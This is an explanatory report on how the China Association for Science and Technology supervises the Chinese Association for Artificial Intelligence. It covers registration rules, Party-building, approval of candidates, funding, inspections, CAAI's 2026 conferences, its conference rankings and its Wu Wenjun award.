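# How the China Association for Science and Technology oversees the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence

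## What CAST and CAAI are, and how CAAI is registered

The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI, 中国人工智能学会), founded in 1981, is China's national learned society for AI. Its members are researchers, and it organises conferences, publishes journals and makes proposals on how universities should teach AI. Like other Chinese learned societies, it answers to two official bodies. The Ministry of Civil Affairs registers it as a legal entity, and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST, 中国科学技术协会) sponsors it and oversees its work. CAST is the official federation of China's scientific societies and works under the leadership of the Communist Party. CAAI is therefore neither a government department nor independent of the state, and how to read its statements on AI depends a good deal on what CAST's oversight involves.

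### CAST, a federation under Party leadership

According to *About Us*, the profile on CAST's English website, two organisations dating from 1950, the All-China Association for Science Popularization and the All-China Federation of Natural Science Societies, decided at a joint congress in September 1958 to merge into CAST. CAST still does the work of both, promoting science among the public and federating learned societies. It has 210 national member societies and local branches across the country.

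The same profile calls CAST China's largest "non-governmental organization" of scientific and technological professionals, which could easily mislead a foreign reader. CAST's charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), defines it as a "people's organisation" (人民团体) led by the Communist Party, and as a bridge between scientists and the Party and government. This status, which the official trade union federation shares, gives CAST seats in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's top political advisory body. CAST's national congress amended the charter in July 2026 but probably didn't change this description of CAST, since *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕* (高, 2026) reports that the congress, in its resolution, praised the amendment for helping CAST serve as a bridge.

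That congress, which meets every five years, also elected a National Committee of 348 members. On 11 July the committee chose Wang Guangqian to succeed Wan Gang as president of CAST. Wang is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a vice-chairman of the CPPCC. Caixin's *人事观察｜中国科协换届 王光谦接替万钢任主席* (2026) also lists him as executive vice-chairman of the China Democratic League, one of the eight small parties that operate under Communist Party leadership. In his first speech, Wang told the new committee that CAST's services must follow wherever the Party directs its central work. *中国科协产生新一届领导机构，王光谦当选主席* (张, 2026) reports this remark and gives the full list of new leaders.

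He Junke, rather than Wang, runs CAST from day to day. *国际科学理事会中期会员大会首次落地北京* (王, 2026), an October 2026 report on an international science meeting in Beijing, lists him as the vice-president in charge of daily work and first secretary of the Secretariat, the office that handles CAST's daily operation. He also heads CAST's leading Party members group (党组) and sits on the Party's Central Committee.

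The leading Party members group is the Party body that leads CAST from within. The Party's constitution provides for such groups in state organs and people's organisations, and tasks them with carrying out Party policy in the host body, deciding its major questions and managing its officials. CAST's group and its Secretariat have largely the same members. The Secretariat has had six members since July, and the leadership pages of CAST's *About Us* list four of them (He, Feng Shenhong, Wang Jinzhan and Zhou Wenbiao) as members of the Party group. The overlap may now be larger, because the list seems to predate the July elections. It still gives a Secretariat post to Meng Qinghai, who belongs to another of the small parties and is not among the new secretaries.

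CAST's important decisions about its societies probably pass through He and the Party group rather than through the president. This inference is based on who holds which post, not on any record of a decision about CAAI.

### How CAAI began

When CAAI was founded, AI research in China was small and its standing was uncertain. *The Development History of AI in China*, a textbook account, dates the shift to more favourable attitudes to the National Science Conference of March 1978, which made the modernisation of science a national aim, and to the early 1980s, when Qian Xuesen and other senior scientists argued for work on AI. CAAI held its founding conference in Changsha, Hunan province, in September 1981 and elected Qin Yuanxun as its first president. During the conference, Yu Guangyuan chaired a large symposium on what AI was and how to regard it, and called it a "newly-emerging science"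 that deserved active support. A year later, CAAI launched China's first academic journal on AI, also in Changsha.

The society then grew as learned societies usually do, by forming specialist committees on intelligent robots, machine learning, pattern recognition, natural language processing and intelligent control, as well as a working committee on education. In 2009 it led an advisory proposal to the national committee on academic degrees and the Ministry of Education to make "intelligent science and technology" a first-level discipline, a top-tier field in which universities award master's degrees and doctorates. *Chinese Association for AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, classes CAAI among networks and collaborative platforms and marks it as non-binding.

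It is not clear which official body sponsored CAAI before CAST. The textbook's account of the founding gives the place, the president and the journal but no sponsor. The present registration rules do not help either, because the State Council, China's cabinet, issued them in 1998, seventeen years after the Changsha conference, and the founders may have faced different requirements in 1981.

### Dual management

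Those rules are the State Council's 1998 Regulations on the Registration and Administration of Social Organizations (*社会团体登记管理条例*). They create what Chinese officials call dual management, in which a society answers to both a registration authority, which grants and withdraws its legal status, and a supervising body (业务主管单位), which sponsors it and oversees its work. For national societies, the registration authority is the Ministry of Civil Affairs. The supervising body can be a State Council department or an organisation authorised by the State Council. CAST is not a ministry and holds the role through this authorisation.

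The State Council has revised the regulations twice, in 2016 and with effect from 17 March 2026. The current version has 37 articles in seven chapters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026). The latest changes cover how trade associations merge or close, who settles the debts, and who completes the paperwork when an association cannot. Neither Xinhua nor Lexis China's summary of the decree, *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026), mentions any change to the division of labour between the two authorities. The 2016 wording is therefore a fair guide to that division, but the 2026 revision also reordered the articles, so the old article numbers may no longer match.

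CAST does not have to register under the regulations because they exempt people's organisations that take part in the CPPCC. CAAI is not exempt, so it must register and have a sponsor.

The founders of a society must first obtain the consent of a supervising body, which examines the proposal. They then register with the civil affairs authority, and the society must meet the conditions for a legal person. This order gives the supervising body a veto, since a group that no authorised body will sponsor cannot apply to register.

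A society under dual management names its supervising body and its registration authority in its charter. The China Computer Federation (CCF), another computing society that CAST supervises, does this in Article 5 of its *中国计算机学会章程*, which its members' congress adopted in October 2023. Under that article, CCF accepts the "professional guidance and supervision" of CAST as supervising body and of the Ministry of Civil Affairs as registration authority. This wording is close to boilerplate. The Fujian Department of Civil Affairs' *社会团体章程示范文本* (2023), a provincial model charter for societies under dual management, has an almost identical sentence with two blanks where the society must fill in the names. CAAI's charter very probably has a similar clause, but these two documents cannot prove its wording.

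To amend CCF's charter, the council first votes on the change and passes it to the members' congress, where it needs a two-thirds majority. The society then has 15 days to submit the text to CAST for review. If CAST consents, the amendment still needs the ministry's approval before it takes effect. CCF needs the same two approvals for several departures from its normal routine, such as holding a congress early or late, extending a term of office, or appointing a president older than 70. In an ordinary election, the congress elects the president, and the charter doesn't require CAST's consent to the result. However, societies are also bound by rules outside their charters, including CAST's own.

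**Reporting each year.** Every registered society goes through an annual inspection by the registration authority. The Ministry of Civil Affairs' *社会团体年度检查办法* (2025), the measures in force since 1 January 2026, set the timetable: the authority publishes its notice by 31 January, and societies prepare their reports by 31 March. The inspection covers

- compliance with the law and with state policy on societies
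- activities under the charter, and any changes to the charter or registration
- changes of leaders and of internal structure
- finances, including where money came from and how the society used it.

The legal representative signs the report, and the society hands in information on its Party organisation at the same time.

CAST reviews societies' annual reports before the ministry does, or at least it used to. *全国性社会团体2016年度工作报告书填报指南*, a guide to the reports that national societies filed for 2016, instructed them to have their supervising body review and stamp the report before it went to the ministry. The new measures may have changed or ended the stamp requirement. But 宋's *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*, a briefing on recent policy for social organisations, still lists the annual inspection among supervising bodies' duties, which suggests that CAST still sees the reports of the societies it sponsors.

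Under CCF's charter, the council proposes closing the society, the congress approves the proposal by a two-thirds vote, and CAST must then agree. A liquidation group settles the debts under the guidance of CAST and other authorities. The society ceases to exist when the ministry removes it from the register. CAST and the ministry supervise the use of any remaining property, which must go to related purposes or to a similar organisation.

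Under the 2026 revision, a supervising body, the registration authority or an interested party can now ask a court to designate the members of a liquidation group. The revision also allows the registration authority to complete a deregistration at the supervising body's request, but Lexis China describes that route as one for trade associations and chambers of commerce. It seems not to apply to CAAI, which is a learned society.

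The two authorities differ most in the penalties they can impose. The Guizhou Department of Civil Affairs' *贵州省社会组织年度检查工作指南* (2026), a provincial guide that restates the regulations as they stood in January, sets out the penalties for a society that refuses inspection. The registration authority warns the society, orders it to correct the fault, and can suspend its activities for a fixed period. In serious cases the authority revokes the society's registration, and criminal conduct leads to prosecution.

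The supervising body has no comparable set of escalating sanctions. According to 宋, the civil affairs departments investigate and punish violations. The supervising body vets the society before it is established, reviews its Party-building and foreign-related activities, requires it to report major matters, and guides it in correcting faults. An official list that the briefing cites assigns 11 of 38 supervisory duties to the registration authority, 9 to the supervising body, and the remaining 18 to industry regulators and to departments such as the police and the tax office.

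CAST therefore cannot remove CAAI from the register by itself. Its legal power is that a society it sponsors must get its consent before amending its charter or dissolving. This power can have an effect without visibly being used, if a society drops a proposal it expects CAST to refuse. The rule's existence is not evidence that CAST has ever refused CAAI anything.

### Belonging to CAST and answering to it

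CAAI is both a member of CAST and a society under its supervision, but the two ties have different sources. Supervision comes from the State Council's regulations. It is a public function that CAST exercises on the state's authority, and a ministry could equally exercise it over a society in its own field. The articles that define a supervising body do not mention membership.

Societies are members of CAST because it is constituted as a federation, and membership brings them under a further layer of rules. CAST's *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019), the general rules for its national societies, cite the State Council's regulations and CAST's charter as their basis, and they require much more than legal compliance. Societies are to serve scientists, innovation, public scientific literacy and "scientific decision-making" by the Party and government. They are also to unite scientists under the Party's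 leadership, uphold the authority of the Central Committee, and strengthen Party-building, which means setting up Party organisations inside each society.

CAST examines charter amendments as a supervising body, and the ministry makes the final decision. CAST can tell its societies what their purpose is without involving the ministry, because it then acts as the head of a federation, under rules that its own National Committee adopted.

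## Party-building, funding and evaluation

CAST's general rules of 2019 also govern how a society organises its Party members, whom it may nominate for office, and what CAST can do when a society breaks them. They apply to societies that CAST supervises and to those it has admitted as members, so they cover CAAI on either ground. CAST may have amended details since 2019, and it has many other rules. Its handbook for societies' staff, *科技社团管理服务法规政策汇编* (2020), collects 74 laws, rules and policy documents under five headings, including Party-building.

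### Party organisations inside societies

Founders who want CAST to sponsor a new society must commit in writing to Party-building. Once the ministry has registered the society, they have six months to hold a members' congress, elect officers and set up a Party organisation. CAAI was founded long before this procedure existed, but CAST also makes a working Party organisation a condition of membership, and it kept that condition in its latest membership rules, *中国科学技术协会团体会员管理办法* (2023).

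The most important Party organisation is the one in the council, which answers to CAST's Party committee for scientific societies (科技社团党委). The secretariat should also have one if it meets the conditions, as should specialist committees and other branches where they can. A guide compiled by a CAST consortium on Party-building, *中国科协所属全国学会分支机构党的工作小组工作指南*, recommends that branches set up working groups of three to seven Party members, normally headed by the branch's chair. A branch that neglects Party work cannot pass its society's regular review.

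*全国学会年检、换届工作提示* (2021), a set of CAST slides for societies' staff, explains how a council forms its Party committee. The committee normally has five members, or seven to eleven if the council includes at least 100 Party members. Committee members come mainly from the society's officers. The president usually becomes Party secretary, but a vice-president takes the post if the president is not in the Party.

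The society draws up a list of nominees while it prepares its council election. It asks the Party committee at each nominee's home institution about their political attitude, conduct and honesty, then sends the list to CAST's Party committee for societies. If that committee agrees, the Party members on the society's standing council vote by secret ballot. The society then reports the result for a second approval, which also needs the consent of the responsible member of CAST's leading Party members group. This group, which leads CAST from within, therefore takes a direct part in some decisions about societies, at least on paper.

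Under this arrangement, the same scientists usually run both the council and its Party committee, so open conflict between the two is unlikely. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell which of them was responsible for a decision.

It is less clear how much say the Party committee has over a society's business. The general rules give the committee a "political core" role but do not list the decisions on which a council must consult it. In June 2025, CAST issued more specific rules for events, *中国科协关于科技社团举办活动的若干管理规定* (2025), which require societies to tie their events closely to the "national mission". They make the president responsible for leading an event, the secretary-general for managing it, and the head of the Party organisation for "political gatekeeping" (政治把关). Any conference that CAAI hosts should therefore have someone responsible for its politics, but CAST did not specify what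 this person must check or whether they can stop an event.

CAST also directs what Party organisations study. In *关于认真学习宣传贯彻党的十九大精神的实施方案* (2017), it told all its societies to treat study of that year's Party Congress as their foremost political task. The Chinese Association of Automation, which covers a field close to CAAI's, provides an example of such work in practice. It reported (中国自动化学会, 2024) that in 2023 its council's Party committee ran sessions on Party history, had well-known scientists give Party lectures, and organised a talk on the latest Party Congress. The secretariat's Party branch held themed study days and recorded oral histories, and Party members led the society's popular science work at grassroots level. Alongside political education, these activities include outreach that a learned society might do anyway.

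CAST ran a scheme with the same mixture in 2021, in which Party organisations from 68 societies visited old revolutionary areas to give technical help, popular science talks and free medical care. CAST's Party committee for societies gave awards to 15 of them, including the automation, computing and electronics societies (*关于表彰2021年“党建强会计划”优秀组织奖的通知*, 2021). CAAI did not receive an award, but it may have taken part. Given CAST's rules, CAAI very likely has a council Party committee, but its membership and activities are unclear.

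### The Party clause in charters

A society's charter is a poor guide to the Party's role in it, because societies in different fields can use almost identical wording. In Article 4 of its charter, CCF undertakes to uphold the Party's overall leadership, set up a Party organisation, carry out Party activities and provide the conditions they need. Article 4 of *北京审计学会章程* (2024), the charter of the Beijing Auditing Society, a local body for people who study auditing, has the same sentence, except that it uses 本会 ("this society") where CCF's charter uses 本学会 ("this learned society").

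Both societies followed official wording. The Central Committee wanted social organisations to write the Party's overall leadership into their charters, and in 2020 the Ministry of Civil Affairs issued a letter on how national societies should do so. CAST forwarded the letter, and its 2021 slides give the sentence in full as standard wording. Shanghai's civil affairs bureau uses it in *社会团体章程示范文本* (2025), with a variant for societies that have fewer than three Party members. The instructions in Fujian's model charter for science societies state that a society should include every clause of the template.

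The wording of a society's Party clause depends more on when the society last revised its charter than on the society itself. A model charter from March 2018 requires a Party organisation but does not mention the Party's overall leadership. Beijing has since adopted a longer clause in *北京市社会团体章程示范文本*, under which the Party organisation also leads any trade union or youth league group in the society. A Beijing support group for people with HIV and chronic liver disease copied that clause word for word into *北京佑安爱心家园章程* (2026). Copying required text can also earn a society points in evaluations. In Chongqing, for example, the civil affairs bureau grades local natural-science societies under *全市性社会组织评估指标（2023年版）* (2023), which gives 8 of its 120 Party-building points for having the required text in the charter.

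CCF and the Beijing Auditing Society differ more in the rest of their charters. The auditing society's charter has a chapter on Party work. The society invites the head of its Party organisation to council meetings and hears the organisation's views on major decisions, large expenses, large donations and foreign-related activities. CCF's charter has no such chapter, but CAST's rules on Party committees bind CCF anyway, so the omission doesn't show that the Party has less say there. CAAI's charter very probably has the standard sentence too, but little could be inferred from it about how much say the Party has in CAAI.

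### Who can stand for office

CAST has much more definite power over candidates. CCF's charter leaves the choice of president to the members' congress, but CAST's general rules add several steps before the vote. A society must apply to CAST six months before its council's term ends and again two months before the congress meets. CAST's Secretariat must approve the second application before the society can hold the congress.

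That second application includes the proposed officers. CAST's slides set a limit of 13, with no more than two from the same institution. CAST forbids societies to put forward candidates it has not approved. If there are more candidates than posts, the society must submit all the names. It must also publish the names of the proposed president, vice-presidents and secretary-general for at least five working days, with details including their political affiliation. Serving or retired officials also need clearance from the body that manages their appointments, which for the most senior is the Party's Central Organization Department.

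A change of president or vice-president between elections also needs CAST's approval before the society begins its own procedure. Members still vote, and the general rules require them to do so by ballot rather than applause, but they can choose only among people CAST has cleared. These rules apply to both CAAI and CCF. It is unclear whether CAST has ever rejected a candidate for CAAI's presidency.

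### Money from CAST and from elsewhere

The general rules allow a society to draw income from membership dues, donations, government and private grants, activities and services within its approved field, interest, and other lawful sources. Conference and training fees count as income from activities. Sponsorship could be a donation or payment for a service, depending on the contract. Societies can also receive money from CAST, but they aren't entitled to a fixed amount. The 2023 membership rules give them the right to apply for CAST's projects and receive support for their activities.

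CAST supports societies in several ways, which affect their budgets differently. Its capacity-building scheme (学会能力提升与改革工程) is for societies themselves, and the Chinese Association of Automation reports that CAST has selected it for the scheme several times. The Young Elite Scientists Sponsorship Program (青年人才托举工程) is for young researchers. A society that takes part gains influence over their careers, but not all of the money is the society's own income. CAST also commissions work from its members, who must accept and complete it.

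The sponsorship programme is also linked to political training. CAST's Party School planned 50 courses for young scientists in 2025, according to *“领航计划”青年科技人才国情研修活动报名通知* (2025). Forty-five of them, with about 80 places each, were open to participants including doctoral students whom CAST had chosen for a special part of the sponsorship programme. The courses covered Party theory, the "spirit of scientists" and the governance of societies, and CAST wanted them to strengthen participants' sense of belonging to the organisation.

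It is unclear how much CAAI receives from CAST, or what share of its income this makes up. CAST's rules set no amounts, but they require every society to publish its annual work report and, for the annual inspection, to file an audit covering the income and spending of all its branches. CAAI's reports and audits would probably show the split between grants and earned income.

CAAI has found partners outside CAST. In 2018, CAAI and the innovation arm of the property developer China Fortune Land Development opened a service centre for CAAI's members in a Beijing science park, as China Daily's *CAAI's service center to settle in Zhongguancun* reports. In December 2023, CAAI hosted the final of an AI competition in Dongguan with a research centre and the city government, according to CAST's *Consensus for CICAS2023 (Dongguan) was released* (2024). Neither report gives the sums involved.

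Many societies also depend on a host institution (支撑单位), which is expected under the general rules to provide staff, funds and material support for the secretariat. The Chinese Institute of Electronics has an even closer link. CAST supervises it, but its secretariat is an institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (中国电子学会, 2022). A low share of CAST grants in a society's accounts therefore would not show that the society was independent of the state.

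To join CAST under the 2023 rules, a society needs lawful income of at least 1 million yuan in each of the previous three years and at least five dedicated staff. Lawful income can include grants, so a society that meets the income threshold may still depend on them.

### Inspections, grades and assessments

The annual inspection is compulsory and mainly checks whether a society keeps the rules. In 2021, CAST reviewed the reports, then the ministry audited a 10% sample and decided the results. According to CAST's slides, the ministry's other evidence comes from the society's own audit, complaints from the public and data searches. The slides also list common faults, none of which concerns the quality of a society's research or its opinions about its field: late elections, too few council meetings, officers above the age limit, poor accounts, branches with separate finances, and prizes that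 are unreported or carry disguised fees.

The slides also give the results for national societies over five years:

| Inspection year | Societies | Pass | Basic pass | Fail | Did not take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 210 | 198 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2016 | 208 | 204 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 208 | 183 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018 | 208 | 169 | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 (3 results pending) | 208 | 185 | 19 | 1 | – |

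Few societies failed outright, but nearly one in five got only a basic pass for 2018. The totals don't identify individual societies, so they don't show CAAI's results. CAAI is not on the slides' list of 31 societies with postponed elections, so it seems not to have had that problem in early 2021.

A society that failed, or got a basic pass two years running, lost its right to apply to the young scientists' programme. A bad result also counted against the society when CAST gave out honours and when the ministry awarded grades, and the ministry could penalise the society for it. A society that missed three inspections in a row faced deregistration. The ministry has since replaced its inspection measures, so some of these consequences may have changed.

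The ministry's grade, by contrast, is voluntary. Under *社会组织评估管理办法* (2026), the rules in force since 1 March 2026, a society applies for a grade from 1A to 5A, valid for five years. Experts visit the society and score its Party-building, basic conditions, internal governance, performance and public reputation. A committee of 11 to 21 members then votes on the grade, and the society can ask for a review. The ministry will not grade a society that missed the previous year's inspection or that a government department has recently fined.

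The Chinese Society of Biotechnology says it spent a year preparing for its grading, against 116 criteria, before a site visit in October 2020 (CSBT, 2025). The ministry gave it a 4A grade the following March, under the old rules. In Shaanxi, assessors of academic societies examine accounts, payrolls, publications and records of Party activities, and look for evidence that the society has made policy proposals to the government (*全省性学术类社团评估查看资料目录*, 2025). The Shaanxi and Chongqing schemes are local, and the ministry may weight the same matters differently for a national society.

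The ministry encourages societies graded 3A or above to take on government contracts, and it can simplify the annual inspection for those graded 4A or 5A. A low grade therefore limits a society's opportunities but does not affect its legal status. It is unclear whether CAAI has applied for a grade or, if so, which one it holds.

CAST separately assesses its members every year and over longer cycles. Under its membership rules, those that do well are to receive greater incentives, but the rules do not include a scoring method. The honours listed by the Chinese Association of Automation give some idea of what CAST and the ministry value. CAST has recognised that association for Party-building, journal publishing and poverty relief, and as an advanced collective within the CAST system. In 2021, the ministry named it a "National Advanced Social Organization". Of these awards, only the one for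 journal publishing is specifically for academic work.

When a society performs badly, CAST can summon its leaders for a talk, order it to correct the fault within a set time, issue a warning and finally expel it. CAST's Secretariat can decide on the milder measures, but a warning or expulsion now needs a decision by the Standing Committee. If a society it supervises commits serious violations, CAST can also ask the ministry to end the supervisory relationship or revoke the society's registration. A society cannot apply for CAST funding while it is under punishment.

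### Can a society with its own income ignore CAST?

If CAAI earned most of its money from conferences, training and sponsors, it could ignore CAST to some extent. A ban on grant applications has little effect on a society that doesn't need grants, and such a society can choose not to compete for CAST's projects.

But CAST's strongest powers don't depend on grants. A society needs CAST's approval for its congress and its candidates, however rich it is. CAST's Party committee for societies has to approve the members of the society's own Party committee. The society also needs CAST's consent to change its name, legal representative or field of work, and it cannot set up a prize without approval. In the 2025 rules on events, CAST warned that it would enforce them through inspections, audits and complaints, and a society that holds more events gives CAST more to inspect.

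CAST's member societies can also recommend researchers for awards, talent programmes and posts in international organisations. A society that lost its membership could no longer do this, and some of its members would probably mind that more than losing a grant.

A society also cannot leave CAST on its own. To end CAST's supervision, the society's members' congress must vote for the change and CAST's Secretariat must approve it. Under dual management, the society would then normally need another official body to sponsor it. To give up membership, a society needs the consent of both its supervising body and CAST's Standing Committee. CAST is CAAI's supervising body, so both consents would have to come from CAST.

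A society with its own income still has considerable freedom in its daily work. The general rules endorse independent and democratic self-government by societies and leave many decisions to them. Members set their own dues. The council appoints the secretary-general and only has to file the appointment with CAST and the ministry. CAAI's council can vote to create a new specialist committee and inform CAST afterwards, but CAAI needs CAST's approval before putting a new candidate for president to a vote.

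## CAAI's leadership, conferences and Wu Wenjun awards

After CAST clears the candidates for office, CAAI's members and council choose among them. CAAI also runs its own conferences and prizes, in which officials take part mostly as speakers, partners and nominators.

### Presidents and council

Under CAST's general rules, a society's highest body is its members' congress. The congress meets every four or five years, needs two-thirds of its members or delegates present, and elects the council and a small supervisory board. The council then elects the president and vice-presidents. CCF departs from these rules because its congress elects the president. CAAI probably follows them, but only its charter could confirm this.

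Under the same rules, three-quarters of the council's members should be front-line scientists, as should two-thirds of the standing council, a smaller body that acts between council meetings. Each election should replace at least a third of the members. A "considerable proportion" should belong to the Party, but the rules set no figure. If CAAI keeps to these proportions, officials and full-time managers are a minority on its council.

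CAAI's first president was Qin Yuanxun, elected in 1981, and the two most recent are Li Deyi and Dai Qionghai. A Hangzhou Dianzi University profile from November 2019 lists Li as president, while Tsinghua University describes Dai as president at a conference in July 2020. Dai probably took over between those dates, or a little earlier if the profile was out of date.

Dai was still president on 5 December 2026. A council's term lasts at most five years, and CAST's rules generally allow a society to postpone its congress by no more than a year. CAAI should therefore have held at least one council election since he took office, and he is very probably in his second term. It would normally be his last, because the rules limit a president to two consecutive terms. It is unclear when CAAI held that election or how the council voted.

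Dai works on computational photography and stereo vision at Tsinghua, where he is dean of the School of Information Science and Technology. According to his Tsinghua biography, he directs the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and won state science prizes in 2008, 2012 and 2016. In March 2025 he was editor-in-chief of the Journal of Intelligent Systems, according to Harbin Engineering University's *Leading Experts Collaborate to Elevate the Journal of Intelligent Systems* (2025). None of these posts is in CAST, but state institutions gave him several of them.

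Li is now CAAI's honorary president. His career was closer to government than Dai's. He is a major general, and the 2019 profile lists him as head of the information science department at the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds much of the country's basic research. CAST's general rules give an honorary president no powers, so any influence Li has probably comes from his standing in the field.

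At least six vice-presidents attended CAAI's congress in December 2026. *智聚天府 创启新程* (2026), 大众网's report on the opening, names the employers of four of them: Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the military's National University of Defense Technology. CAAI's leaders are therefore mostly working academics, as the rules are meant to ensure, but they are state employees.

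CAAI had 43 specialist committees and eight working committees under its council in 2022, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Professor Yang Xiaokang Elected Member of the Chinese Association* (2022). The university also calls CAAI a 4A society, so the Ministry of Civil Affairs had evidently graded it by then, though that grade may since have expired.

### Conferences and the officials who attend them

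CAAI's larger conferences combine research talks with industry exhibitions, usually with a university or local government as a partner. Three conferences in the autumn and winter of 2026 drew rather different groups of attendees.

The China Intelligent Industry Summit is aimed at companies. CAAI held the fifteenth summit in Shenzhen in early September, with 12 parallel forums on subjects such as computing infrastructure, embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) and industrial uses of large models. 孙 (2026), in *2026第十五届中国智能产业高峰论坛举行*, reports that an official from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented the government's plans for AI in manufacturing. Hua Xuchu, a member of the leading Party members group of Guangdong's science association, promised to support academic exchange and help bring research and industry to the province. Guangdong's association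 is CAST's provincial counterpart, and Hua's speech is the clearest sign of the CAST system's involvement in any of the three events.

The Asian Conference on Artificial Intelligence Technology is more academic and international. CAAI and the Computational Intelligence Society of IEEE, the international engineering association, scheduled the tenth for 30 October to 1 November in Chongqing. The call for papers, 网易's *ACAIT2026丨第十届亚洲人工智能技术大会征稿通知*, lists Dai and Cesare Alippi of the Polytechnic University of Milan as co-chairs, and committee members from Canada, Japan, Britain, Australia and the United States. Papers had to be in English. The organisers would recommend accepted papers to partner journals, including one of CAAI's own, and IEEE would publish the rest as proceedings.

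The organising committees include no government officials, but they do include several administrators from Chongqing University of Technology, the local organiser. One of the publicity chairs heads the propaganda department of the university's Party committee. At a Chinese university this department also handles ordinary publicity, so the appointment is little evidence of control over the papers.

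The Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence is CAAI's general meeting for the field. The 2026 congress, held in Chengdu on 5 and 6 December, was also the annual meeting of deans of AI schools, and more than 1,000 people attended. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China organised it. The 11 main speakers included Dai, three university presidents, and managers from Lenovo, Ant Group, the chip company Kunlunxin and China Southern Power Grid. 新闻晨报's *2026中国人工智能大会（CCAI2026）举办* (2026) lists large-model safety among the subjects of more than 30 smaller forums.

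Weng Qiwen, director of the industry ministry's centre for small and medium-sized enterprises, was the official who spoke at the opening. The centre and CAAI launched a partnership at the event to help smaller firms adopt AI. 大众网 names no speaker from CAST. Someone from CAST may have attended, but the centre was CAAI's most prominent government partner that day.

Local governments have their own reasons to take part. Chengdu's core AI industry was worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2025, up about 39% from the year before, and a congress brings researchers and companies to the city. The mayor spoke when the same congress met there in 2021, according to Sichuan University's *Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence Convened in Chengdu* (2021). In 2020, a district government in Hangzhou co-hosted CAAI's Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference, and a vice-governor of Zhejiang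 attended.

CAAI also shares events with other societies. In August 2026, its pattern recognition committee met during a conference on pattern recognition and computer vision in Harbin, alongside committees from CCF, the Chinese Association of Automation and the China Society of Image and Graphics. According to Harbin Engineering University's *“Artificial Intelligence +” Empowers Industrial Innovation and Development* (2026), a CAAI vice-president and a provincial government official spoke at the opening.

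Officials' speeches at opening ceremonies show that CAAI deals directly with ministries and local governments and doesn't always need to go through CAST. They are weak evidence about who chose the programme.

### The list of recommended conferences

CAAI also influences researchers through its list of recommended conferences and journals, which sorts them into classes A, B and C within each area of AI. An undated copy covers conferences in 11 areas, from machine learning to AI chips. It includes SIGIR-AP, an information retrieval conference that first met in late 2023, so the copy probably dates from 2023 or later.

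In general AI, class A has four conferences: AAAI, IJCAI, UAI and CAAI's own international conference, CICAI. AAAI and IJCAI are two of the oldest international meetings in the field, and UAI specialises in reasoning under uncertainty. The main European AI conference, ECAI, is in class B. CAAI ranked two of its own journals lower than CICAI, in class B with the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research.

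CICAI's place on the list does not seem neutral, since CAAI benefits if researchers send their best work there. But the list as a whole is fairly conventional. Few researchers would object to its class A conferences in machine learning, which are COLT, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

AI ethics, safety and governance did much worse, with only two conferences, both in class C. Researchers in the area could still submit to class A machine learning conferences, but a department that relied on the list would give them little credit for publishing at a specialist one.

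CAAI released a new edition at the Chengdu congress on 5 December 2026. 大众网 reports the release but not the rankings, so it is unclear whether CICAI kept its place or the safety conferences moved up.

CCF's rival list is older and better known. CCF has published it since 2010, and in October 2026 OpenAlex, a free database of academic literature, included it in a collection of trusted journal lists from around the world. Xinhua reports that only two Chinese lists were selected, CCF's and one from a data company, so CAAI's was not included.

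CCF and CAAI have also disagreed about IJCAI, which CCF has downgraded but CAAI's undated list puts in class A. The new edition may have brought the two closer, but the earlier difference suggests that CAST leaves such academic judgements to its societies.

Societies can try to get institutions to use their rankings. In July 2026, the agricultural society presented a graded list of 252 journals at a forum during CAST's annual meeting. 高 (2026), in *2026中国科技期刊发展论坛发布多项成果*, quotes the society's vice-president as saying that it was promoting the list for use in promotions, degrees, awards and the recommendation of talent. If universities use a list this way, a paper's class can affect whether its author gets a job or a doctorate. Universities and researchers can also ignore a list. According to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to IJCAI after CCF downgraded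 it, and they still submitted more than anyone else.

### How CAAI chooses the Wu Wenjun award winners

CAAI's main prize is the Wu Wenjun Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Award, named after an AI pioneer who was once the society's honorary president. Under CAST's 2019 rules, a society seeking membership should in principle have a science prize.

CAAI's notice on nominations for 2021 lists eight award categories: highest achievement, outstanding contribution, natural science, technological invention, scientific and technological progress, outstanding young researchers, a special award for chips, and doctoral dissertations.

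A university team could not nominate its own invention for an award. Leading universities, major research institutes, large state enterprise groups and CAAI's corporate members could nominate their own staff's projects. Provincial science associations, science departments and AI societies could also nominate projects, as could CAAI's specialist committees. Individual experts could nominate too, including members of the two national academies, earlier winners of the top awards, holders of certain state talent titles and members of CAAI's council. The notice seems to require at least five experts to nominate jointly.

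The invention needed a patent, at least two years of use, and an appraisal or acceptance report from a relevant body. CAAI carries out appraisals itself and showed some of them in Chengdu, so it could in principle appraise a technology and later judge it for a prize. Classified work and projects that had already won a national or provincial award were ineligible.

The nominator filled in the forms online by 15 August and sent a paper copy by 25 August. CAAI then checked the documents and published the nominations by 20 September. Reviewers assessed them remotely until mid-October, and a panel met to make a first selection, which CAAI also published. A final panel met in the second half of November. CAAI planned to confirm and announce the results in mid-December and hold the ceremony at the end of the month or later.

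Nominators could ask CAAI to exclude particular reviewers if they gave reasons and evidence. This is a useful safeguard because the field is small and CAAI's own council members and corporate members can nominate for the prize. The notice gives no government department a vote at any stage.

The Wu Wenjun award is a society's prize, not a state prize, although it has a state registration number, 国科奖社证字第0218号. The character 社 marks it as a prize from a non-government body. The Ministry of Science and Technology has general oversight of such prizes, while CAST and the Ministry of Civil Affairs can find problems through the annual inspection. It is unclear who pays for the awards, as the 2021 notice sets no nomination fee and names no sponsor.

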